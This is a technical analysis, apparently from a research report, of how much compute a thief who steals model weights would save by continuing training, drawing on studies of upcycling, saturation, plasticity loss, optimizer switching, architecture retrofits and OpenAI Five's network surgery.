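Alibaba's developers chose upcycling for a run of similar length. They trained the Marco models on 5.1 trillion tokens after the conversion, about ten times the amount at which the OLMo model lost its lead. If the crossover always came near 500 billion tokens, upcycling would have been a mistake. The decision looks better if the crossover comes at a fixed share of the dense model's training. Jiang and colleagues write that developers of models such as Qwen3 use up to 36 trillion tokens. A quarter of that is 9 trillion, so upcycling would still be ahead at 5.1 trillion.

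No experiment has tested which of these is right, because nobody has repeated the OLMo comparison with dense models trained for different lengths of time. For a thief with a dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the crossover could come after 500 billion tokens or after nearly 4 trillion. The Marco models beat other models with similar numbers of active weights, but Jiang and colleagues didn't train the same design from scratch for 5.1 trillion tokens, so their results don't show when the crossover would come.

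### How many leading models are still dense

Upcycling needs a dense model to start from, and few of the leading models of 2026 seem to be dense. The exact number is unknown because the developers of the strongest closed models seldom publish their architectures. Muennighoff and colleagues wrote in 2024 that frontier models in industry were MoEs, giving Gemini 1.5 and, reportedly, GPT-4 as examples. *EMO* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the most capable MoEs. These examples can't show how many dense models remain, but the trend toward MoEs is clear among developers that disclose their designs.

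The dense models in the upcycling experiments are either small, like Qwen3-0.6B-Base and OLMo-1B, or from an earlier generation, like Nemotron-4 15B. The weights of many such models are free to download, so upcycling them doesn't require theft. Upcycling may therefore help the thief's competitors, who can convert an open dense model, more than it helps the thief.

A thief who takes a current frontier model will most likely have an MoE already. The remaining ways to enlarge it are to add layers or experts. Jin and colleagues went from 8 experts to 128 in stages, giving the new experts random weights. Their model ended with a slightly higher loss than one that had 128 experts from the start (1.017 against 0.994), but it used 10% fewer processor hours. If the stolen model is dense, upcycling is most useful for a run that is short compared with the original training. No one has measured the crossover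 point for a run of several trillion tokens, so the thief would not know whether upcycling still helps at that scale.

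## Why heavily trained weights gain less from further training

Under the upcycling law of Liew and colleagues, the longer a dense model has trained before conversion, the less each further token lowers the loss afterward. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) found the same decline, known as saturation, in continued pretraining and model growth. This matters for theft because the models most worth stealing have usually been trained for a very long time.

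### The saturation law

Liew and Kato trained source models with 15 million to 1 billion weights on general web text, saved checkpoints along the way, and started a second stage of training from those checkpoints. In some runs they kept the model the same size and trained it on code or mathematics, which made up only about 0.3% of the original text. In others they enlarged the model by stacking its layers or widening it, then continued training on web text. The project took more than 450 runs but only about 3,000 processor hours, because the models were small.

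This formula fitted the losses best:

loss = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ × ln D₁) + E

The formula has the same structure as the upcycling law, with D₁ for the tokens used to train the source model and D₂ for those used in the second stage. Training the source model for longer lowers the starting loss through the factor D₁^(−α₁), but it also slows later improvement through the term α₃ × ln D₁, which is the saturation effect. α₂ sets how fast the loss would fall without saturation, A sets the scale, and E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training. To cover models of different sizes, Liew and Kato add a term that shrinks as the number of weights grows.

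Without α₃, training the source for longer would lower the reducible part of the loss by the same proportion, however long the second stage lasted. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes a law of that kind. Liew and Kato compared it with their own law on a model with 0.1 billion weights. For growth by stacking, their law had a typical error of 0.0028, against 0.0077 for the other. For continued pretraining on code, the errors were 0.0016 and 0.0022, so the evidence for saturation is much stronger for growth.

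The law with α₃ was also the best fit for runs that replayed old data and for runs that started from a checkpoint saved before the final learning-rate decay. A thief who obtained that earlier checkpoint would therefore still face saturation.

For a model doubled in depth by stacking, the published coefficients are A = 33.4, α₁ = 0.087, α₂ = 0.119 and α₃ = 0.003. With these values, the factor A × D₁^(−α₁) is 4.5 for a source trained on 9 billion tokens and 3.8 for one trained on 74 billion, so the heavily trained source has the lower starting loss. The exponent of D₂, which is −α₂ + α₃ ln D₁, is −0.050 for the first source and −0.044 for the second, so the heavily trained source then improves more slowly.

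| Starting point | Exponent of further tokens | Fall in loss from 100 to 200 billion further tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Source trained on 9 billion tokens | −0.050 | 0.044 |
| Source trained on 74 billion tokens | −0.044 | 0.037 |
| Source trained on 15 trillion tokens (extrapolated) | −0.028 | 0.023 |
| Random weights | −0.092 | 0.062 |

Because the published coefficients are rounded, the absolute losses they give are wrong by about 0.2, but the changes in loss they give are much more reliable. Between 148 and 258 billion tokens of further training, the measured loss fell by 0.034 for the lightly trained source and 0.030 for the heavily trained one, and the law gives 0.035 and 0.030. The figure for 15 trillion tokens is much less certain, since every source in the experiments was trained on less than a hundredth of that amount.

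Saturation is weaker when the model stays the same size and trains on a new domain. For code, α₂ is 0.126 and α₃ only 0.001, so the exponent goes from −0.103 for a source trained on 9 billion tokens to −0.096 for one trained on 15 trillion. By this estimate, a thief loses little to saturation when teaching a stolen model a new domain, but a lot when enlarging it.

If the model keeps the same size and data, Liew and Kato expect the loss to depend only on D₁ + D₂, as in one uninterrupted run. The saving of D₀ / (D₀ + D₁) calculated earlier for continued pretraining depends on the same assumption. But for growth by stacking, a formula based on total tokens had about nine times the error of the saturation law, so the earlier estimate shouldn't be used for an enlarged model.

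### When training from scratch overtakes a grown model

Liew and Kato also stacked models with 0.5 billion weights into models with 1 billion and compared them with 1-billion-weight models trained from scratch. They gave the models trained from scratch as many tokens as the stacked models received after stacking, so the comparison leaves out the compute already spent on the smaller models. With few tokens, every stacked model was better. As the number of tokens increased, the stacked models' losses levelled off, and training from scratch eventually gave the better model.

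Du and colleagues found no such reversal, even in their run of 750 billion tokens. Their seed models had trained on only 10 billion tokens, which should reduce saturation, but some of Liew and Kato's source models had trained just as briefly, so this may not fully explain the different results. The two groups also used different growth factors and training settings, either of which could have moved the crossover point.

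To estimate what happens at larger sizes, Liew and Kato calculated the same threshold D\* as for upcycling. This is the number of tokens at which a run from scratch catches up, if every training phase has the same number of tokens. For a source model with 100 billion weights, they got 13 trillion tokens, so a run on stolen weights could be very long before training from scratch would become the better choice.

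The estimate is unreliable, though. If α₃ were 0.0033 instead of 0.0030, which would still round to the published value, the threshold would fall to roughly 10 billion tokens with the other coefficients unchanged. The formula also gives a threshold of about 100 trillion tokens for a source with 0.5 billion weights, which is hard to reconcile with the test at that size, where the longest runs used 258 billion further tokens.

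### Whether a lightly trained source can end up better

According to the law, a model started from lightly trained weights should eventually overtake one started from heavily trained weights. The two effects of D₁ cancel when α₃ × ln D₂ equals α₁. With the published coefficients, this happens at about 4 trillion further tokens, whatever D₁ is. Beyond that point, a thief would do better with a copy saved early in the laboratory's run than with the finished model. But rounding makes this number nearly meaningless too. Values of α₃ between 0.0025 and 0.0035 put the crossing anywhere from about 60 billion to more than 1,000 trillion tokens.

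Liew and Kato looked for the crossing in longer runs and didn't clearly find it. In the 0.5-to-1-billion test, the source trained on 74 billion tokens still had a lower loss than the one trained on 9 billion, but the gap shrank from 0.0083 after 148 billion further tokens to 0.0043 after 258 billion. Each loss was uncertain by 0.0012 to 0.0016.

A lead of 0.0043 equals roughly 20 billion tokens of further training. The source needed 65 billion extra tokens to gain that lead, though each took about half as much compute because the source was half the size. Someone who stole the heavily trained source instead of making the lightly trained one would have shortened a run of 258 billion tokens by about 7%.

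They also stacked a model with 15 million weights into one with 30 million and trained it on up to 28 billion tokens. At the end, the results from a source trained on 0.3 billion tokens and from one trained 32 times as long, on 9 billion, differed by 0.002, well within the estimated error of 0.006.

For a thief, this convergence matters more than whether the curves cross. Once they merge, stolen weights are no more useful than starting weights the thief could have trained with little compute. It is still unknown how many tokens a frontier-size model would need to reach that point.

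### Why more sunk compute still gives a better model

In the growth experiments of Wang and colleagues, seeds with more sunk compute produced better enlarged models. That seems to contradict Liew and Kato, but the same scores also show saturation:

| Seed's training | Score just after enlargement | Score after the extra training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 steps | 35.7 | 42.1 | 6.4 |
| 48,000 steps | 42.3 | 47.2 | 4.9 |
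| 96,000 steps | 46.2 | 48.5 | 2.3 |

The most heavily trained seed reached the highest score but gained the least from the extra training. Wang and colleagues emphasise the score, while Liew and Kato emphasise the rate of improvement. In a short second stage, the better start outweighs the slower improvement. Wang and colleagues trained each enlarged model on about 59 billion tokens, less than a sixth of what the finished seed had been trained on. The slower improvement matters more in a longer run, such as Liew and Kato's, where the second stage used up to 3.5 times as many tokens as even the heavily trained source had been trained on.

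Factors other than saturation may explain part of the decline in Wang and colleagues' gains. The 96,000-step seed had been through the final decay of its learning rate, and benchmark scores become harder to raise as they get higher. Their scores are therefore consistent with saturation but don't isolate its effect.

Wang and colleagues advise training the enlarged model with compute of at least the same order of magnitude as was used to train its seed. Their advice is meant for matching training from scratch when the seed's compute counts toward the total. A thief did not have to supply that compute, so they can stop much earlier.

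### Ossification and overtraining

Earlier work had found that trained weights can be a poor starting point. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it. It scored 74.4% on images it hadn't seen, compared with 78.0% for a classifier trained on all the data from random weights. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but those runs took about as long as training from scratch, and the networks seemed to have forgotten what they learned in the first stage. The size of the penalty may not carry over to language models, because they are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, whereas these classifiers go over a small dataset many times.

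*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) studied language models trained on English text and then on Python code. Pretraining on English helped greatly when there was little Python. One pretrained model with 40 million weights did as well after 300,000 characters of Python as a model trained from scratch on about a thousand times as much. Under the paper's fitted law, that thousandfold advantage shrinks by a factor of about 6.6 for every tenfold increase in the amount of Python.

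When Python training data was abundant, the smallest models did better trained from scratch than starting from pretrained weights. Hernandez and colleagues called this *ossification*, because the pretrained weights seemed to have hardened and no longer adapted well. Even 10 or 100 times the data that such a model would normally need didn't close the gap. They noted that large models might behave differently and that better tuning might have solved the problem.

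*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion weights. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored about 2% lower on several benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about the same as the 1.5-trillion-token one. Two 7-billion-weight models showed no such decline, including one trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

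Springer and colleagues traced the decline to the weights becoming more sensitive to change as training continues. When they added random noise of a fixed size to small models, it raised the loss more in models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. After a warm start, a long second stage of training gives the model time to relearn abilities it lost when its weights changed, so these results are a better guide to the problems a thief would have with a short fine-tuning run than with a long continuation.

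The final decay of the learning rate may cause part of this sensitivity. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) reports that decay leaves the model at a sharper minimum, where a small change in the weights raises the loss more, and that this worsens forgetting during fine-tuning. A stolen model has usually gone through that decay.

Liew and Kato found a possible sign of the same problem in the second stage. When they trained 1-billion-weight models on code, the more heavily trained ones generally had larger gradients. They take this to mean that those weights lie in a steeper region, where further training is harder, but the finding is a correlation. Neither the size of the weights nor the variability of the loss changed consistently with the amount of earlier training. Limiting the size of the gradients doesn't seem to be enough to prevent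 saturation, since Liew and Kato did so in every run.

### Whether larger models keep their plasticity

*Plasticity* is a model's ability to learn new material. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured how long models of different sizes keep it. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens per turn. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell and then discarded the copy.

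At first, most of the models learned Vietnamese faster after more cycles, because what they had learned from the other languages helped. Later they learned it more slowly. This decline began after the first cycle in the smallest models, but not until after the seventh in the 83-million-weight model. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of data can't be the only cause.

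For a model with P weights, outside the tables that translate between tokens and internal representations, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate that the decline begins after

T = 0.000013 × P^0.827

turns of 5 billion tokens. This gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Both numbers agree with what Springer and colleagues observed, although the training was very different. Applied to a model with 100 billion weights, the formula gives about 80 trillion tokens, more than twice the 36 trillion that the developers of models such as Qwen3 use.

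By this estimate, a stolen frontier model might still learn from further training as easily as it ever did. But the estimate extrapolates to 100 billion weights, over 300 times the size of the largest model tested. For a mixture of experts, it is also unclear whether P should count all the weights or only the active ones.

The estimate doesn't rule out saturation either. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues say a model starts losing plasticity when additional earlier training makes its results on new data worse. Saturation begins sooner, when additional earlier training still improves the results but each further token adds less. A large stolen model could therefore be far from losing plasticity and still gain little from being enlarged.

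### Possible remedies

One remedy is stronger weight decay, but the laboratory has to apply it when training the source model. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly toward zero during training. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) shows that stronger decay can leave a model easier to adapt, even though its pretraining loss is higher. A thief gets whatever setting the laboratory chose, and a laboratory that cares only about the finished model has little reason to accept the higher loss.

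A thief could instead alter the weights before the second stage. Ash and Adams multiplied all the weights by a factor below one and added a little random noise. In their image experiments, this closed the gap to training from scratch and kept much of the time saved. *FIRE* (2026) tests another partial reset on a language model with 0.1 billion weights. The longer the unmodified model had trained on its first dataset, the worse it did in the second stage, while the model reset with *FIRE* kept performing well. Resetting all the weights gave worse results than leaving them alone. But the first dataset was WikiText-103, which has only about 100 million tokens, and the model's validation loss was already rising from repeated training on it. A frontier model is trained on trillions of tokens, and the same reset could destroy knowledge that would take a lot of compute to relearn.

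It is also hard to tell which weights need repair. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for inactive units, growing weights, and attention that had become too narrow or too diffuse. Each problem appeared in some models, but none consistently accompanied the loss of plasticity. In one model, more than 95% of the units in one layer were nearly inactive, but the smaller model that lost the most plasticity showed no increase in nearly inactive units after its fifth cycle.

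Liew and Kato suggest measuring saturation instead of trying to reduce it. A developer fits one loss curve to warm-started runs and another to runs from scratch, then chooses the method with the lower predicted loss at the planned number of tokens. A thief could fit the warm-started curve with a single stolen checkpoint, because only D₂, the number of tokens in the new run, has to vary. The from-scratch curve is harder to fit because the thief would have to estimate it from much smaller models. A small error in the slope of either curve could reverse the decision for a run of several trillion tokens.

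## Which newer methods old weights can adopt

Old weights lose value because of saturation, but also because training methods improve, and a newer method may work less well on a model that didn't start with it. How stolen weights compare with training from scratch under the best current recipe depends on β, the share of recent progress that still works on them.

Some improvements require no training. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) lists better prompting, better tool use and cheaper ways of running a model among the improvements that developers can apply immediately. A thief can apply these to the stolen model without warm-starting a new run.

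The same note, which Forethought describes as rough, includes a toy model in which new training methods work as well on an existing model as on a new one. Compute already used keeps its original value, while each new operation counts for more as methods improve. Even in this best case, old training takes less compute to replace over time. Once methods are four times as efficient, a run from scratch needs only 2.5 × 10²⁸ operations to match a model that took 10²⁹, so a thief who steals that model saves only a quarter of the compute the laboratory used. The theft still saves the same percentage of the compute needed to reach a fixed target, but the amount saved is smaller.

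### Better data that arrives late

Old weights can learn from better data, as the continued pretraining experiments showed. But a thief can only add new data after the laboratory's training, which is a disadvantage for some data.

Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, measured how large it is. They trained models with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens. Some were trained only on general text. For others, up to 5% of the tokens came from one of three specialised collections, covering symbolic music, mathematical proofs and chemistry. Each collection had about 300 million tokens and was repeated up to 33 times. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the specialised data, which only some had been trained on earlier.

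Early exposure gave a lower final loss in all three domains:

| Collection | Reduction in loss from early exposure | Tokens needed with early exposure to match 200 billion without it |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 114 billion |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 128 billion |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 143 billion |

(The token counts follow from the published speed-ups of 1.75, 1.56 and 1.40.)

These results are better for a thief than the paper's title suggests. Someone who steals the model trained on general text and fine-tunes it on music gets a result that would otherwise take 114 billion tokens of pretraining. The late start reduces the value of the stolen training by 29 to 43%, depending on the domain.

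Replay, which here meant mixing 10% general text into the fine-tuning, helped the models without early exposure, but they still did clearly worse than models that had early exposure and no replay. Baek and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. A model that trains only on a small collection starts to do worse on held-out text after about five passes, but it can train on the same collection dozens of times if general text is mixed in.

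The disadvantage of adding data late depends on how unusual the data is. In a test of English-to-Japanese translation, the benefit of early exposure fell from about 5% to 2% as the share of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining rose from 0.1% to 10%. A frontier laboratory trains on very broad data, which should protect a thief from much of the loss. Very small collections can even work better when added late, as 30 million tokens of music did when added in the last tenth of pretraining instead of mixed in from the start. However, the benefit of early exposure grew with model size up to 3 billion weights, so it could be larger for a frontier model.

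A thief who tests the model right after adding new data could also overlook the problem. The 2026 paper *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* follows models through general pretraining, then training on music, then on instructions. It reports that models with and without early exposure to music performed about equally well on it right after the music stage, but after the instruction stage, those without early exposure had often forgotten more.

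All of this applies when data is scarce. The continued training by Ibrahim and colleagues is a better guide for a thief with hundreds of billions of new tokens.

### Muon on weights trained with AdamW

AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models, scales each weight's step separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats a whole table of weights as one object and evens out the step across the table's directions. Suppose the gradient of a table with four weights has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) at every step:

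- AdamW makes all four changes about the same size, so its step has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). This alters how the table responds when both inputs rise together. If one input rises while the other falls by the same amount, the changes cancel and the response stays as it was.
- Muon's step has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which alters both responses equally.

Over a long run, Muon and AdamW produce different weights. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained small models with each optimizer and calculated the stable rank of their weight matrices, which measures how evenly a matrix's strength is spread over its directions. It averaged 115 with Muon and 66 with AdamW.

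Muon is worth having for its compute efficiency, which *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) puts at about twice that of Adam. The paper lists Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 among the models trained with Muon. Results in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) fit that efficiency estimate. After 24 billion tokens, models with 1.2 billion weights reached a loss of 2.943 with AdamW, a close relative of Adam, and 2.895 with Muon. Training with AdamW on eight times as many tokens lowered the loss to 2.801, or by about 0.047 per doubling. Muon's 0.048 advantage was therefore equivalent to roughly one doubling of the data.

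Early tests suggested that a thief with AdamW-trained weights couldn't easily switch to Muon. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned models with both optimizers and got the best results when the optimizer matched the one used in pretraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Meta's Llama 2-7B solved 61.7% of the test problems when trained with Adam and 57.4% when trained with Muon. They suspect that Muon's steps disrupt the structure that Adam left in the weights. Training small add-on tables instead of the weights themselves reduced the gap, but it can't replace large-scale further training.

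Zhao and colleagues tested something closer to a warm start. At each step they used Muon with a fixed probability and AdamW otherwise. They tried seven probabilities in pretraining and combined each with the same seven in a second stage. In one series of experiments, the second stage continued pretraining on the original kind of data. Matching the optimizers across stages helped when all 49 combinations shared one learning rate, but the advantage disappeared once the rate was tuned for each combination. Using Muon for more steps in either stage lowered the loss, so switching to it did little harm and brought some benefit.

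The two groups got different results with the same model, Llama 2-7B. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on a broad mixture of tasks, Muon gave the higher average score, 41.2 against 38.2. Qu and colleagues trained it on one narrow task at a time and got a result less favourable to Muon. A long continuation of training on varied text is more like the broad mixture, so Zhao and colleagues' result is probably the better guide for a thief.

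The learning rate still needs its own pilot run. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Muon worked best at about a third of AdamW's rate and did much worse at higher rates. For AdamW-trained weights, Zhao and colleagues found that the same rate worked best for every mixture of optimizers, probably because they had scaled Muon's steps to match the size of AdamW's. Changing optimizers within a run isn't harmful in itself. In *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026), runs that switched from Muon to AdamW near the end did better than runs that kept Muon at a fixed rate.

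Switching from AdamW to Muon at fine-tuning doesn't bring the gains that pretraining with Muon would have. Zhao and colleagues pretrained models on 193 billion tokens with either AdamW or Muon, then fine-tuned both with Muon. The model pretrained with AdamW averaged 21.9 on six benchmarks, and the one pretrained with Muon averaged 27.6.

That ordering may not hold everywhere. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on mathematics. The Muon-trained models balanced learning and forgetting better after 1.2 billion tokens of pretraining, but the AdamW-trained models did so from 19.2 billion tokens (320 per weight) on. Zhao and colleagues used a model twenty times as large and stopped at about 160 tokens per weight, so either difference could explain the conflicting results. Stolen weights trained with AdamW may therefore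 be less of a handicap than the benchmark scores suggest, and a thief who takes a recent model may get Muon-trained weights anyway.

### New forms of attention

Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, using a list of numbers called a key, and then collects information from a second list called a value. Several attention heads do this in parallel. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several heads share keys and values. When Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues introduced it in 2023, they converted models that already had ordinary attention by merging the heads' keys and values and training further, which they called uptraining. The method is an early precedent for replacing part of a trained model's architecture, but a frontier model stolen today would probably already have grouped-query attention or a successor.

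The more recent precedent is DeepSeek's sparse attention. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it was the only change in architecture from the last version of V3.1, and DeepSeek added it through continued training. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A small component, the indexer, gives every earlier token a score.
2. The model keeps the tokens with the highest scores.
3. Full attention covers only those tokens.

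If the model keeps 2,048 tokens in a text of 128,000, full attention for the last token covers 1.6% of the text. The indexer still scores all the earlier tokens, but it uses much shorter lists of numbers.

*LatentIndex* (2026) shows how a developer can add such an indexer to an existing model, in this case DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The developer first freezes the model and trains the indexer to predict where the existing attention is strongest. Full attention stays on, so the model's outputs don't change. The developer then turns on the selection and trains the whole model to predict text, while the indexer continues to learn from the attention.

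DeepSeek added sparse attention to V3.1 by continuing training from its weights, and a thief could do the same with stolen weights. This would mainly reduce the compute needed for long texts, in training and in use. It isn't a way to lower the loss. The old weights also restrict the design, which is why DeepSeek built its sparse attention on the compressed format for keys and values that V3.1 already used.

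Some attention changes may work best when used from the start of training. *Gated Sparse Attention* also describes a gate that multiplies the attention's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. The gate allows higher learning rates without instability and reduces the share of attention that goes to the first token from 47% to under 5%. A developer could add a gate to old weights and initially set it to have no effect. But the added stability would help only the remaining training, and the model might still concentrate its attention on the first token.

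### Rearranging the layers

McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) changed much more of the architecture in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*. They turned ordinary models into depth-recurrent ones, which run the same block of layers several times for each token. Such a model can use more computation on a hard problem without having more weights.

Researchers kept eight of the 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, using two for the beginning, four for a repeated block and two for the end. They added a new table that combines the block's output with the original input before each repetition. They then trained this model, and one with the same design but random starting weights, on 120 billion tokens, repeating the block 32 times on average.

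The model built from Llama layers began with a higher loss than the randomly initialized model, but its loss soon fell below the other's and stayed lower. At the end of the comparison, it also had higher accuracy on every benchmark, whatever the number of repetitions. Half of a model's layers were therefore a much better start than random weights, even in an arrangement they had never trained in.

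McLeish and colleagues extended the two loss curves and estimate that the curves would meet after about 950 billion tokens. They think this is probably too low, because the curves were not quite straight on the scale used to extend them. The estimate also extends eight times beyond the data. Llama-3.2-1B, the source model, had trained on 9 trillion tokens, so the curves would cross at about a tenth of its training. In the upcycling experiment with OLMo-1B, the crossover came at a quarter. The two ratios are only loosely comparable, because Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by cutting down a larger model and training it on the outputs of larger models.

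Models altered this way need some extra training to recover. In another test, McLeish and colleagues kept 16 of the 22 layers of the 1.1-billion-weight TinyLlama and trained the result on 26 billion tokens that included many worked problems and instructions. It scored 32.7% on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. Adding an earlier stage of training on 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text raised the score to 37.7%. The same extra stage improved the unmodified TinyLlama by only 1.3 points, so most of the benefit came from helping the model recover from the alterations. This stage used less than 1% as many tokens as TinyLlama's original training, which used 3 trillion, though each token took more compute because the altered model repeats some layers.

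After the repair, the recurrent model solved 51.2% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 45.2% for the unmodified model. But changes can interact, so a thief who tests each one separately could miss some failures. The recurrent model's training broke down with AdamW but stayed stable with Muon, while the choice of optimizer made almost no difference for the unmodified TinyLlama.

### Tokenizer, sparsity and precision

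**A new tokenizer** splits text into different tokens. The table that turns tokens into internal representations and the table that turns the final representation into predictions each have one row per token, so the developer has to rebuild both. Tokens in both vocabularies can keep their rows, and a new token's row can start as the average of the rows for the old tokens that spelled it. The two tables hold a quarter of all the weights in the models of Zhao and colleagues, which have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. With the same vocabulary, they would hold under 3% of the weights in a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights and representations of 10,000 numbers.

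The remaining layers also have to adjust, because they learned to process words in the old pieces. A thief couldn't calculate the training needed from the size of the tables, and would need a pilot run. The usual reason to change is that a better tokenizer needs fewer tokens for the same text, particularly in languages that the old one splits into many pieces. The thief would also have to measure loss per character instead of per token, since the two tokenizers divide the text differently.

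**A different degree of sparsity** means a different ratio of total experts to experts used for each token in a mixture-of-experts model. A thief can make this change when starting from old weights, but the mixed results of Wang and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues suggest that a much sparser model may turn out somewhat worse.

**Lower precision** is easier to adopt because it mostly affects the arithmetic. A developer can keep an accurate copy of the weights for the small optimizer steps and round the weights only for the large multiplications. Training in 8 bits, as in the continued training that led to DeepSeek V3.1 and Composer 2, saves processor time even though the number of operations stays the same.

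Training below 8 bits may be harder with inherited weights. Coarse formats usually apply one scale to a group of numbers, so a single large value can cause the small ones in its group to round to zero. Liu and colleagues found that AdamW-trained models concentrate more of their activations in a few values than Muon-trained ones. If the same holds for frontier models, older weights could be a worse starting point for 4-bit training, but the experiment didn't test this.

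### OpenAI Five and Rerun

These experiments change one or two things at a time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where changes accumulated. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2, for ten months while the game, the network and the training method all kept changing. OpenAI had already committed most of the project's compute to this one model, so it could scale up only by training it for longer.

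At each change, the team altered the network so that it played as well as before, then continued training. It called this surgery and did it more than twenty times, about once every two weeks. In April 2019 the system beat the world champions. The whole run took about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² operations.

OpenAI then trained a second system, Rerun, from random weights with the final design. Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, a fifth as much as OpenAI Five, and won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. Rerun was still improving when the team stopped training it. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five, which had undergone repeated surgeries, levelled off at a lower skill.

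Surgery was still the right choice during development. By the team's simple estimate, restarting after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10. Surgery also let the team move the system to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match, when there was no time to train from scratch. Rerun could use the final design only because the earlier run had produced it. A thief who has the weights but not the newest recipe is in a similar position to the team during development. If the thief also has the recipe, their position is closer to the team's at the end, when starting again took less compute and gave a better result.

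The fivefold difference is a poor estimate of what a language model would lose, for several reasons:

- OpenAI Five's compute included failed experiments and restarts from earlier versions, which a thief would not repeat.
- The game itself changed, so some of the early training taught the system to play under rules that no longer applied. Most of what a language model learns from old text remains useful.
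- The system learned by playing against itself. A weak or outdated strategy therefore affected the data it trained on next, whereas a developer chooses a language model's text independently of the model.
- The network had only 159 million weights and a different architecture from today's language models.
- A thief would probably make one or two large changes, not twenty.

Rerun is thus better evidence that an inherited design can limit a model than evidence of how much it costs.

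### What transfers, and at what price

| Improvement | Transfer to old weights | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompting and tools | cheap | no training needed |
| Plentiful new data | cheap | continued pretraining with up to 10 billion weights |
| Muon for the remaining training | cheap after tuning | models with 1.2 billion weights |
| 8-bit training | cheap | DeepSeek V3.1, Composer 2 |
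| Sparse attention | at a price | DeepSeek-V3.2, which needed further training |
| Rearranged layers | at a price | recurrent models with about 1 billion weights |
| More experts, equally many active | at a price | small models, mixed results |
| New tokenizer | at a price | reasoning from the architecture |
| Early exposure to scarce data | needs a fresh start | models with up to 3 billion weights |
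| Muon's gains on the original training | needs a fresh start | models with 1.2 billion weights, with one conflicting result |
| Many design changes at once | probably needs a fresh start | OpenAI Five, an imperfect parallel |

None of these experiments found a method that old weights can't use at all, but only a fresh run gets the benefit of using a method from the beginning. A thief who adds 1 trillion tokens to a model trained on 15 trillion can use Muon for only the last sixteenth of the training, even if the switch goes perfectly. If the continuation is as long as the original run, Muon could improve half of the training, but by then the thief is closer to the point where a run from scratch catches up.

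## Estimating the saving for a particular thief

Each saving measured so far comes from one experiment, with one source model and one budget. An estimate for a particular thief has to account for that thief's computing power and methods. Matthew Barnett gives a simple formula for this in *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023), a report from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The report is theoretical and doesn't test the formula on real warm starts.

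### Barnett's model

Barnett rates a model by the compute that a run from scratch would need to reach the same performance. Counted in operations of the old recipe, this is the model's effective compute. After a warm start it is

effective compute = β × P × C + A

- A is the effective compute of the stolen model.
- C is the thief's budget, the compute spent after the warm start.
- P is the efficiency of the thief's recipe relative to the one that produced the stolen model.
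- β is the share of that efficiency that old weights can use.

A run from scratch with the same budget reaches P × C, so the thief's gain is

gain = (β × P × C + A) / (P × C)

If β is 1, this comes to 1 + A/(P × C). The stolen weights matter a lot to a thief who could produce little effective compute alone, and hardly at all to one who could produce much more than A.

Barnett applied the model to a laboratory that recycles its own latest model every year. Suppose each new run has r times the effective compute of the previous one. The latest run contributes 1, the one before it 1/r, the one before that 1/r², and so on, for a total of r/(r − 1) times the latest run's compute. In 2023, Barnett put the growth of training compute at 4.2-fold a year, which gives a maximum gain of 1.3x. Counting better software as well raised growth to 10.5-fold and lowered the maximum gain to 1.1x. The gain would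 reach about 4x only if budgets grew as slowly as 1.3-fold a year.

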